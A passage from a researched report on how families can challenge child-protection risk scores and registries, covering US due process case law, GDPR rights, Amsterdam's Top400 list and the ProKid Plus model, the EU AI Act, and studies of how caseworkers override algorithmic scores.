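The US Constitution bars states from taking a person's liberty without due process of law. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this protection. Since the 1970s, courts have looked for "stigma plus", a damaging label together with a concrete legal burden. Two federal appeals courts have applied that test to child-abuse registries.

In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), New York State had listed Anna Valmonte on its child abuse register after she slapped her 11-year-old daughter in the face. The county needed only "some credible evidence" to support the listing. Childcare employers had to check the register, and any who hired a listed person had to explain why in writing. The state had to prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) only after an employer had turned the person down because of the listing. The Court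 of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the rules for employers were the "plus" required in addition to stigma, and that the procedure carried too high a risk of error. About three quarters of those who sought expungement had succeeded, which the judges took as a sign that the register contained many mistakes. New York has required a preponderance of the evidence at the investigation stage since 2022.

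*Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (2009) began when a 15-year-old girl accused her father and stepmother, Craig and Wendy Humphries, of abuse. Police arrested the couple. One court declared them factually innocent and another found the allegations untrue, but they remained on California's Child Abuse Central Index. State law gave them no way to challenge the listing except to ask the investigators to change their minds. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that the listing did more than harm their reputations, because agencies had to consult the index before granting licences and other benefits. It held that California must promptly tell people they are listed and give them "some kind of hearing", though not necessarily before listing them.

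Pennsylvania's courts have gone further for teachers. In 2023 the Commonwealth Court held that teachers must have notice and a hearing before the state lists them, because schools learn of an allegation and may dismiss them for it. The state responded by introducing a hearing on whether there was prima facie evidence, meaning enough to support the allegation if nobody rebutted it. When a teacher challenged the new process, the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2025) reaffirmed that the hearing must include the basic elements of due process.

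Five other people asked the court to extend the right to everyone. In the court's opinion, *A.W. v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, Wojcik (2025) rejected the state's argument that the case was moot because four of the five were no longer on the registry. Judge Wojcik wrote that, by the state's reasoning, nobody harmed by the process could ever challenge it. But the court refused to rule for the five without examining the facts more fully, and the case continued. In August, Thornton (2026) asked the US Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether a state may list people before giving them a meaningful hearing.

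These cases would give Dana little help with her score. Pennsylvania does not give employers unfounded or general reports in background checks, and Allegheny does not show employers its scores, so she faces neither public stigma nor a legal bar to a job. She could argue that an unwanted investigation is enough of a burden, since the Constitution also protects family life, but neither *Valmonte* nor *Humphries* decided that question.

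### Rectification and erasure in Europe

Article 16 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. They do not have to show any harm. An organisation normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two more. While it checks, the person can usually demand under Article 18 that it stop using the disputed data, unless an important public interest justifies continuing to use it. The organisation must also pass the correction to anyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

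In Denmark, Dana could use Article 16 to have the stranger's baby removed from her file without having to work out which computer system had made the mistake. The school's report is harder to correct because it accurately records what the school alleged. A municipality must keep documents that matter to a case, so the report would probably stay in the file with a note that the investigation did not support the allegation. A formula that counts reports would not take that note into account.

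Article 17 gives people a right to erasure when an organisation no longer needs their data, has processed it unlawfully, or has lost a dispute over their objection to its use. The right does not apply where processing is necessary for a legal obligation, or for a task in the public interest or under official authority, and child protection fits both descriptions. Research and statistics are also exempt where erasure would seriously impair the work. Because these exceptions depend on necessity, a parent can still argue that a municipality no longer needs an unfounded report from ten years ago.

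Article 21 may suit a scored parent better. It lets people object, on grounds specific to their situation, to processing for public tasks, including profiling. The authority must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. A mother could accept that a report stays in her file but object to a model using it.

### Accurate records and fixed weights

A correction changes one family's data but not the formula that produces the score. Villumsen and Rosholm describe the Danish model as a static mathematical formula that contains no personal data and does not learn from new cases once it is in use. A parent therefore has nothing to correct in the model itself under Article 16. Danish law also excludes from the right to correction any data that researchers use only for research or statistics, as they did with the records that trained the model.

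Allegheny's weights also stay the same until the county rebuilds the model. Even then, one corrected file among tens of thousands would barely change them. If the matching program had made the same kind of mistake in thousands of files, correcting them all and retraining the model could change the weights, but no parent could request that for everyone.

Most of the records that raise a family's score may be accurate. Walter (2026) reported in the Marshall Project's *Moms of Black Newborns Often Flagged to Police Over Drug Use Claims* that child-welfare agencies had referred Black families to the police 14,000 times without confirming the allegations, which often began with unreliable hospital drug tests. Suppose a hospital reports a mother for drug use because of a false positive test, the child-welfare agency refers her to the police, and the police arrest her. The report, the referral and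 the booking all took place, so each agency can truthfully tell her that its record is accurate.

Pennsylvania's registry has a similar imbalance. Black people make up 12 percent of the state's population and 23 percent of those on the registry, according to research that Boden cites, though the researchers could get data from only two of the 67 counties. Individual appeals can remove incorrect listings, but a parent who was scrutinised more closely than her neighbours and did miss a medical appointment has no error to correct.

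Poverty and disability leave accurate records too. A mother treated for depression at a publicly funded clinic cannot dispute the record of her treatment. She might want to explain that she has recovered, or that her sister helps with the children. European law would let her add a statement to complete her file, but neither the Danish formula nor Allegheny's has a variable for such a statement. Only the people who choose the variables can change what the model counts, as Allegheny did when it dropped its public-benefits variables in 2018.

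## Appealing a score or the decision it influenced

A parent whose records are all accurate may still think the agency should have left her family alone. People can usually appeal an official decision that changes their legal position, such as a court order or a registry listing. Opening an investigation doesn't change anyone's legal position. A caseworker comes to the house and talks to the children, but the law mostly treats the visit as preparation for a possible later decision.

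The score has usually stopped mattering by the time of that later decision. If Dana Marlow's caseworker had thought the children were in danger, the county could have gone to court, where the judge would have asked whether they were safe at home. Dana's lawyer might prove that her score of 18 should have been 9, but the judge would still have the caseworker's evidence, and American family courts seldom exclude evidence because of a flaw in how the investigation began. But the caseworker found nothing, so there is no court case and Dana has no decision to appeal.

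Campaigners in Amsterdam spent almost six years trying to get around this obstacle. The list they fought was a crime-prevention measure, though it involved child-protection records and youth-care agencies.

### Amsterdam's list of 400

Amsterdam started the Top400 in November 2015 for people aged 12 to 23 whom it feared would become serious offenders. It had kept a list of repeat offenders, the Top600, since 2011. Each person on the Top400 had a director, who drew up a plan and coordinated the police, schools, probation service and care agencies. About forty organisations took part, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022), a letter from Mayor Femke Halsema to the city council. These organisations included several youth-protection agencies and the Child Protection Council, which advises Dutch courts on whether to intervene in a family.

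Child-protection records also helped to put children on the list. *Top400*, a report by the researcher Fieke Jansen for the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), a Dutch group that brings test cases, lists the criteria that appeared on the city's website in 2021. One route required an arrest on suspicion of a "high-impact crime" such as robbery, burglary or aggravated assault, plus three of seven care criteria. These included being placed under supervision, changing primary school at least three times, and involvement in a domestic violence incident, even as a victim or witness. A boy under court-ordered supervision who had changed primary school three times and seen his father hit his mother would have qualified after one arrest for street robbery, even if no court convicted him.

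A person stayed on the list for at least two years. Schools had to report actual and expected absences to the director. The director could also ask street coaches, who patrol for nuisance, to watch someone and report back. The city's care services also screened younger siblings.

Anyone contesting his place on the list would first have had to work out which criteria applied. The mayor wrote in 2022 that entry through the criteria had always required at least two arrests, but the website had described routes that needed only one. *Person-centred approach*, an official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register last changed in September 2025, also describes routes that need only one. By then the city called the programme Safe Alternative.

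| Date | Police criteria | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016, trial group | Selection by the police model ProKid Plus and at least one arrest | A check by hand that entry was proportionate |
| 2021, first route | One arrest for a high-impact crime in five years | Three of seven care criteria |
| 2021, second route | One arrest as a suspect in five years | Other police contacts, or police contacts of people close to the person |
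| November 2022, per the mayor | Two arrests, one of them for a high-impact crime | Three care signals |
| September 2025, per the register | One arrest for a high-impact crime in five years, or two arrests for other offences in two years | Three care criteria |

### The single use of ProKid Plus

In July 2016 the city tried choosing people for the list with ProKid Plus, a model the Dutch police had developed. The model used police records to estimate which young people would go on to serious crime. It looked at incidents in which the person was a suspect, incidents recorded at the person's home address, and the records of people arrested with them. The city added 125 children and young adults to the list this way.

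PILP's page on the case, *Top 400*, lists being a victim or witness of a crime among the factors for this group, along with police contacts of people who shared the home. The mayor replied that nobody had entered the group only as a victim or witness, because everyone also needed an arrest. Both accounts can be true, since a boy with one minor arrest could have reached the threshold partly because someone had burgled his flat or because the police had come to the door about his stepfather.

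The city then dropped the model. Its explanation appears in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Leijten, Kwint en Van Nispen* (2022), the justice minister's answers to members of the lower house of parliament. A scientific study had found ProKid Plus convincingly predictive, but young people and their parents could not understand how it weighed the risk factors. The city said it took this complaint seriously and went back to fixed criteria, which it could explain.

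This is a rare example of an authority giving up a model because the people it scored could not understand it. According to the city's internal papers, another reason was that officials struggled to justify some of the selections. In a December 2016 memo to the mayor, they wrote that it was hard to tell parents why their children were on the list when the children had not committed any serious offence. In a 2017 memo, officials acknowledged that the behaviour of some children did not seem to justify such intensive attention. A simpler formula would have been easier to explain, but parents could still have objected that their children had done too little to be on the list.

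A briefing also told staff who spoke with parents "DO NOT NAME" the system, the likelihood of an offence or the predictive value. The mayor said the city explained to families at the time, in a letter and at parents' meetings, why their children had been put on the list. Unless those letters went further than the briefing allowed, parents learned that their child was on a list but not that a model had chosen him.

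The Dutch police also told the minister that they no longer used the model. In 2022 they had started to develop another, ProKid 23-, to flag people under 23 who might be drifting into crime, but had not built it or decided whether to use it. That December, the mayor told councillors she had no plans to use any algorithm to select people for the list.

### Why nobody could appeal a listing

Members of parliament asked whether the children and families had enough legal protection. The minister passed on the city's answer that a listing was not a decision under the General Administrative Law Act, so nobody could object to it or appeal it. That Act covers written decisions by which an authority changes someone's rights or duties. Formally, a listing on the Top400 changed neither, because each partner used powers it already had, such as the school's power to report truancy and the police's power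 to stop a teenager in the street.

People on the list could still use data protection law. The letter telling them they had been listed came with an explanation of their rights, including the right to ask the city to erase their data. The mayor ruled on each request. Under Dutch law, an authority's refusal of such a request does count as a decision, so the person could object to it and then go to court. The minister reported that people had objected to refusals several times since the two lists began, and that no objection had succeeded.

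The minister did not say how many objections there had been or why the city rejected them. In the Netherlands an objection goes back to the authority that made the decision, and the mayor who ruled on these requests also chaired the steering group that ran the list. Nobody independent would look at the case unless the person went to court. In Pennsylvania, where the agency must prove its case to a judge, nearly everyone whose registry appeal was decided in 2024 won. The two groups are very different, but the contrast suggests that every listing in Amsterdam was not necessarily right just because no objection succeeded.

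An erasure request also required the city to consider only whether it had a lawful reason to hold the data, a narrower question than most parents would have wanted to ask. A mother who thought two years of supervision was out of proportion to what her son had done could say so, but she had to present it as an argument about data.

There was also an informal route. According to the register, the analyst who compiles the list, the person who prepares the file and the director can each reverse a selection, and the mayor wrote that people could ask the director about the criteria. A director who knew the family might well have corrected an obvious mistake. But the director also reported on the young person and decided how closely to watch him, so arguing with the director was risky.

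### The coalition and the mayor

PILP asked the city for its documents on the Top400 in January 2020 and received more than 4,000 pages only after going to court. That was the only lawsuit in the dispute. In September 2022, PILP wrote to the city on behalf of several organisations to preserve the option of suing. Jansen's report and Nirit Peled's documentary *Mothers*, about women whose sons were on the lists, came out that November.

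Halsema defended the programme in her letter a week later. Of the people added to the list in 2022, 88 percent already had a criminal measure from a court, such as probation, and 70 percent had been arrested for a high-impact crime in the previous year. The criteria did not include ethnicity, nationality or postcode. She agreed that parents had probably felt left out in the early years and promised to involve them more, but rejected the claim that the city stepped in too early.

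Those percentages are a reasonable answer to press reports about a boy listed for stealing a can of cola. But they describe the people who joined in 2022, not the 125 whom ProKid Plus helped choose six years earlier. Omitting ethnicity also does not establish who ended up on the list. *Predictive policing of minors*, a page by the Digital Freedom Fund, which paid for PILP's legal work, cites PILP's finding that only 11 percent of the children on the list were white.

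EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026), an account by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the coalition's lawyer concluded it could sue for breaches of the GDPR, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the right to private and family life. Few people who had been on the list wanted to be visible in a lawsuit, so Bits of Freedom prepared to sue in its own name. The coalition demanded that the city end covert observation by street coaches, stop the compulsory sharing of information with schools, compensate the people the algorithm had selected, and acknowledge that selecting them that way was unethical.

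In negotiations, city officials agreed to end the covert observation and limit what directors shared with schools, and they rewrote the policy documents to match. The two sides were discussing the wording of a settlement when the officials took it to the mayor, whose approval looked like a formality. She refused to sign because she did not think the city had done anything unlawful.

By then the concessions had weakened the planned lawsuit, because a judge would have been reviewing practices the city had already changed and an algorithm it had stopped using years before. The coalition decided it would probably lose and a loss might encourage other cities, so it did not sue. The Digital Freedom Fund, which had granted almost €97,000 for research and litigation, records the result as a partial win before litigation. Nobody received compensation or an apology.

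Bits of Freedom wrote that the city used the algorithm for two years, but the government says the city used it only once, in July 2016. The city probably did run it only once, but the 125 people the algorithm helped choose had to stay on the list for at least two years.

### What replaced the list

The programme also changed because of research on reoffending. In November 2023 the Dutch justice ministry's research centre found that the Top600 did not stop its members reoffending, and that a comparable group outside the list reoffended slightly less, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025). The study covered the older list, but the city decided to replace both lists.

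Amstelveen, a neighbouring town that takes part in the Top600, described the plan in *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025). From 2026 one method would replace the Top600, Safe Alternative and a third programme for people rising in organised crime. No one would join the old lists in the second half of 2025. Partners such as the police, city districts and prisons could nominate people, and the group would decide on each case using fixed criteria and a judgement of the person's circumstances. The partners would check regularly whether supervision was still proportionate, instead of waiting two years. Preventing younger siblings from turning to crime would no longer be a goal, because people had wrongly assumed that the whole family was on a list.

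Bits of Freedom's *Our highlights* (2025) celebrated that Amsterdam had "finally pulled the plug" on the Top400 by the end of that year. The list ended, but Amstelveen's letter still provides for directors to supervise young people who are "sliding" into crime, so a teenager in the same situation could be assigned a director under the new method.

The new method might be fairer to someone whose record looks worse than his behaviour, because the partners can consider his circumstances. It is also harder to dispute, because a parent can check whether the police arrested her son twice, but she cannot easily disprove a group's judgement that he needs supervision unless she hears the reasons and can answer them.

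Amstelveen's letter promises better safeguards: a panel that includes parents and former participants, outside advice on whether the criteria are lawful, privacy audits and a supervisory committee. Amsterdam had promised its council that such a committee would start in 2024 to examine people's legal protection under Safe Alternative, but the partners postponed it until after the new method began. These safeguards would all look at the system as a whole, and the letter mentions no way for an individual to appeal. A Dutch decree in Staatsblad (2024), the official gazette, makes a mayor or municipal executive the contact point for data requests to partnerships of this kind, so the old route through data protection law remains.

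### Due process at the screening stage

American parents do not have that route. They would have to argue that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles them to a procedure that state law does not provide. The Supreme Court set the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man, Eldridge, whose disability benefits were stopped without a prior hearing. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure and how much a better one would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedures. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards and recover any money he was owed.

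When applied to screening, the test clearly rules out a hearing before the investigation. An agency may need to reach a child within hours, and a hearing would give a parent who is hurting a child time to hide the evidence. A county that receives thousands of reports a year could not hold a hearing on each.

The balance looks different once an investigation has closed. The risk of error is substantial, since a score can rest on a stranger's history and nobody who knows the family checks it. Sending Dana the score and the records behind it would take little work and would have exposed the mistaken entry at once. The county would no longer have a reason to keep her from preparing for a visit. Unlike Eldridge, she has no later hearing where she could correct the error.

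But courts reach the balancing test only if the government has deprived someone of liberty or property, which is harder to argue about an investigation. In *Croft v. Westmoreland County Children and Youth Services* (1997), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania wrote that the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free of child-abuse investigations. It still sided with the father, whom a caseworker had made leave his home because of an anonymous rumour that had passed through several people. The court held that the county needed reasonable suspicion before it could separate him from his daughter.

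Pennsylvania parents can bring a judge in early by refusing to let the caseworker into the house. The state's Supreme Court held in *In re Y.W.-B.* (2021) that a court can order a home visit only if there is probable cause to believe it will turn up evidence of abuse or neglect. A score of 18 is a prediction about the next two years, not evidence of current conditions in the home, so it should count for little toward probable cause. In court, the parent's lawyer could challenge the allegation itself, although the county would not have to mention the score. Many parents do not know they can refuse, or fear that refusing will make them look guilty.

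### When American courts have required an explanation

Courts have been more demanding when a formula took away something a person was legally entitled to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after a formula cut the budgets for their care at home. The state had refused to show them the formula on the grounds that it was a trade secret. The federal court rejected that reason, and the plaintiffs' experts were able to examine how the state had built the formula. The state had discarded most of its historical records because of errors and gaps, and fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it to set budgets violated due process, and also faulted how the state explained cuts and handled appeals.

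*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results and the district used to decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers could not see the company's code or the data needed to recalculate their own scores, and an expert with far more access to the system could not reproduce them. The district would not promptly correct a known mistake, because recalculating one score could change everyone else's. The judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial and rejected the teachers' other main claims. He did not order the company to publish its code, reasoning that if a public body could not reconcile a secret formula with due process, the remedy was to stop the body from using it. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

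The Idaho and Houston cases point to different remedies, and the Houston one would help a scored family more. Since 2020, Allegheny County has offered its model's weights to anyone who asks, so Dana could get what the Idaho plaintiffs had to sue for. But like the Houston teachers, she cannot see her own data, so she cannot check her score.

A county would have two good answers to a lawsuit that relied on these cases. First, the Idaho plaintiffs had a legal right to care and the Houston teachers had employment contracts, while no parent has a comparable right to be left out of an investigation. Second, the formula in each case nearly decided the outcome. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more lenient toward a risk score that was one factor among several. Eric Loomis, who had been sentenced to six years in prison, objected that he could not see how a commercial tool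 had weighed his answers. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had not relied on the score alone and Loomis could check the facts that went into it. It required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits.

Dana could use part of the Loomis ruling against the county. Loomis had at least seen the inputs to his score, and she has not seen hers. Allegheny's software also makes an investigation the default for a family like hers.

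No court appears to have ruled on a family's challenge to a child-protection score. The Hackneys, a Pittsburgh-area couple who suspected that the Allegheny tool had flagged them, complained to federal civil rights officials. A parent who sued would have to show that the score caused the investigation, and for that she would need the score, which the county will not give her. She might get it only after persuading a judge to let the lawsuit proceed without it.

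### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is unlawful unless the person has agreed to it, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A child-protection agency would normally have to rely on such a law. Under the regulation's preamble, which is not binding, these decisions should not concern a child.

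Agencies have had an easy answer to these challenges, because a human always makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 weakened that answer. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her a general outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

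The EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision itself because the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the law would leave a gap, because the company that knew how the score worked could say it had decided nothing, while the bank that made the decision could not explain the score. A parent dealing with a child-protection screening supervisor faces almost the same gap.

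The Court did not define how strongly a decision must rely on a score to meet its test. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in April 2023, when it found that Uber had not shown that its staff were more than symbolically involved in removing drivers from its app. Judges will therefore probably give more weight to what staff do with a score than to the fact that staff have the final say.

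If an EU city used Allegheny's rules, families with scores of 18 or more would have the best case, because the default would be to investigate them. The city could be asked how often supervisors departed from that default. If they nearly always followed it, the score would closely resemble SCHUFA's. A family with a 15 would have a weaker case, because the supervisor would see the score with no default. The city could reply that the share of general reports investigated in Allegheny rose only slightly after the tool was introduced, which suggests that supervisors often made the same decision as they would have without it.

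The Danish plan is further from being an automated decision under SCHUFA, because the score triggered no default decision. Before SCHUFA, the law firm Poul Schmith advised that social workers would always make the decision. That is probably still right if they would have given the score as little weight as the firm assumed. A court would now want evidence like the first pilot's ratings from before and after workers saw the score.

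A family would also have to show that an investigation affects it as significantly as a legal decision would. The refusal of a loan was enough in SCHUFA. An investigation in which a caseworker questions a child at school and can start proceedings to remove her seems at least as serious, although no ruling has settled the question.

Amsterdam used ProKid Plus before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but anyone who stayed on the list for the full two years would still have been on it then. In response to a GDPR challenge, the city would have pointed to the manual check that staff made for every person. The challenge would have depended mostly on whether that check ever kept anyone off the list, and neither the mayor nor the minister said whether it did.

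### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment of facts directly linked to a crime. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom (2025) argued in their *Reactie*, a submission to the Dutch data protection authority, that the ban covers risk profiling in crime prevention. That reading would rule out a new ProKid Plus, at least if the police relied on the model alone. Adding a requirement of one arrest might be enough to take it outside the ban.

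The Dutch government told parliament that ProKid Plus was not artificial intelligence because it did not learn by itself. That alone would not put it outside the Act, whose definition of AI includes systems that stay fixed once they are in use. But the European Commission's guidance excludes some simple statistical methods, and an agency with a formula as simple as Denmark's, which uses nine variables, might rely on that exclusion.

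Child protection does not appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Three entries come close:

- Systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. This could cover a model that decides which families are offered help, but a screening score does not measure eligibility.
- Systems that estimate a person's risk of becoming the victim of a crime. This describes a child-abuse score quite well, but the entry applies only to law enforcement bodies and those acting for them.
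- Systems that law enforcement bodies use to assess a person's risk of offending. A police model such as ProKid Plus would fit here if the ban did not already cover it.

A municipal screening tool like the Danish one is therefore probably not on the list. The Commission can add uses within the areas already listed, which include essential public services, so it might be able to add such tools without a new law.

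Classification matters to families because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a supervisor's involvement would not defeat the claim. But a parent would still have to persuade someone that opening an investigation is a decision, and she would be entitled only to an explanation, not to a new outcome. The Act also lets people complain to a regulator if they think a system breaks its rules. According to the Tweede Kamer answers, the Dutch government had pressed for this right.

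The Act originally applied the high-risk rules and Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only systems that those rules class as high-risk, so families probably cannot use it before December 2027. Public authorities already using a high-risk system have until August 2030 to make it comply.

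## Whether staff notice and override wrong scores

Agencies that give families no way to appeal a score often say that a person makes the decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, for example, wrote in 2024 that its call screeners "always maintain the discretion" to treat the score as one consideration among others. That discretion helps a family with a wrong score only if staff notice the error and act on it.

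Staff can catch some kinds of wrong scores much more easily than others. The software may miscalculate a score from correct records. A record may be false, as in the invented case of Dana Marlow, whose file lists the removal of another woman's baby. Or every record may be true but have little to do with the child's life now.

### How often supervisors override the default

An override is a staff decision that departs from the score's recommendation. Under the first version of the Allegheny tool, the highest-scoring reports were labeled "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could still screen them out. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, supervisors investigated about 61 percent of these reports.

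Two studies also counted overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data from the tool's first 17 months, and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used data up to May 2018. Both left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and families who already had an open case.

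| Source | What it counts | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | "Mandatory" cases under the first version | About 61 percent |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Cases that staff saw labelled "mandatory" | 66 percent |
| Cheng and colleagues | Children labelled "mandatory" | 79 percent |

The last figure is probably higher partly because counting children gives large families more weight. By each count, supervisors overrode the "mandatory" label in at least a fifth of the cases that had it. The figures do not show whether they overrode it in the right cases. A supervisor might screen out a high-scoring report because the caller seems unreliable, or because too few caseworkers are free.

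Most of the screeners who answered a survey for the county's evaluation said they had at times seen a score that looked wrong, though the team was small, with 23 positions in April 2019. By then the county had added the function that lets staff report a score that seems wrong or surprising. Families cannot use this function, but they could recognise some errors that no screener would.

### Decisions made on miscalculated scores

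The software fault that showed Allegheny's screeners some wrong scores also let researchers test whether staff correct them. Until December 2017, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the software could treat a parent with a long history as having none. In the tool's first version, some records lowered the score, so a false zero could raise or lower it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score staff saw with the one they should have seen for 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

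Staff coped well with scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. If a family's correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the score staff saw made little difference to how likely they were to investigate, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators, who could not see the scores, later opened a case for more than half of the reports with understated scores in the 11-to-15 range, compared with 15 percent of the others.

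Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as correctly scored reports with the same score. At the top, they investigated 57 percent of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label. Many of those families probably had fairly high correct scores, so staff might have investigated some of them anyway. But a parent who complains about a score will nearly always think it is too high, which is the error staff were less likely to correct.

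The pattern does not prove that anyone noticed a wrong score, because the fault affected the tool's inputs but not the underlying records, which screeners could still open. A screener who relied on the records and the phone call could have departed from a wrong score without knowing it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the values it used instead of only the score. Their comparison was imperfect, because a recalculated score could include facts the county learned later, such as the name of a different suspected abuser.

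They also wondered whether newcomers would do as well, since the screeners they studied had learned the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of Allegheny's screeners, found that the decisions of less experienced staff followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked there before the tool. Of nine screeners whom other researchers interviewed in 2021, four had never done the job without the tool. The results from the first 17 months may therefore overstate how well staff would cope with a similar fault today.

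### What staff do with a score that surprises them

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers met to decide which reports to investigate, and the county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, so they could hear how staff dealt with unexpected scores. The teams spent about 12 minutes on a report and looked up the score only after an initial discussion.

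Staff moved on if the score agreed with the team's view, and the researchers never heard anyone question such a score. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted the team's view, staff usually attributed the difference to faults in the tool.

Some of these explanations were good. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. Others were guesses, such as when staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though this tool did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used.

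Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and both times the team became more cautious. After seeing a score of 16, one team reconsidered a report of physical abuse it had planned to screen out. After seeing a score of 20, another team contacted colleagues already working with the family about a new allegation of sexual abuse.

The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions. Their sample was small, though, and the results are consistent with a ten-point higher score being associated with up to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The recordings date from soon after Douglas County introduced the tool, which it has since updated. A wrong score does little harm if staff ignore it. That was easier in Douglas County, whose tool did not require any particular action, than it is in Allegheny, where a supervisor has to override a default to ignore a score of 18.

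For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. Staff overrode scores mostly because of facts the tool left out. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because it included a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, repeated reports had probably raised the score, but the screeners thought the parents were reporting each other during a dispute. Staff also corrected a score that was too low when a caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool had not counted.

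One worker dismissed a parent's old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers. This kind of judgement can help a family whose record is accurate but outdated. But it doesn't change how much weight the tool gives the record, so the next screener may see the same high score and take it more seriously.

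The county deliberately told staff little about how the model worked because the model's designers feared that staff would enter data to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out themselves. They guessed scores before running the tool, and some ran it twice, once with a family member left out, to see how much that person's records affected the score. A screener can easily tell that a score of 19 is surprising, but she may not know which record to question when she reports it.

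Danish social workers changed their ratings more often. In the 208-case pilot of Decision Support, they did so in 21 percent of cases after seeing the tool's score, according to Hansen and colleagues. One raised a 16-year-old's rating from 4 to 8. Another kept a rating of 9 for a two-year-old whom the tool had scored 1.

Both cases involve the weight given to age, the weakness the auditors criticised most. The Danish formula gives a 16-year-old with no history a 7. The first social worker may therefore have accepted a score that depended heavily on the child's age, while the second resisted a score that was low partly because the child was two. The rate of change alone cannot show which response was more common.

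The social workers and the tool also used their scales differently. About half of the workers' final ratings were 5, 6 or 7, and they seldom used the extremes, whereas the tool's developers had set each band to contain an equal share of past cases. A worker might therefore change a rating just to fit the tool's scale. The pilot ratings also had no effect on families, so staff had less reason to think hard about a disagreement than in a real decision.

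### Whether staff decide better with a score

None of these studies can establish whether children were safer when staff saw a score. *Better Together?*, by the economists Grimon and Mills, tested this in a randomised trial that followed 4,681 children in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five could see scores for a random half of households, and they recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

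Children whose scores were visible to the teams went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index combining six hospital measures of possible harm was also slightly lower for these children, and that result met the threshold. The teams did not investigate more children overall, or more with high scores, but their notes contained more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation.

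Staff kept full discretion throughout the trial, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate what stricter rules would have done. When staff could not see the scores, the children scored 20 whom they chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average. When staff could see the scores, the children in that group suffered much less harm, so a rule requiring staff to investigate every child scored 20 would probably have added little. Grimon and Mills also estimated results for a system that investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent of children regardless of staff judgment. Even under assumptions that favoured this system, it did no better for children's health than staff who could see the scores, but the difference was too small to prove that staff were better.

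Staff judgement can be less fair than the scores. When the teams had no scores, they investigated Black children with low predicted risk far more often than other children with similar predictions, a gap that nearly disappeared when they had scores. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that overriding a score always corrects a mistake.

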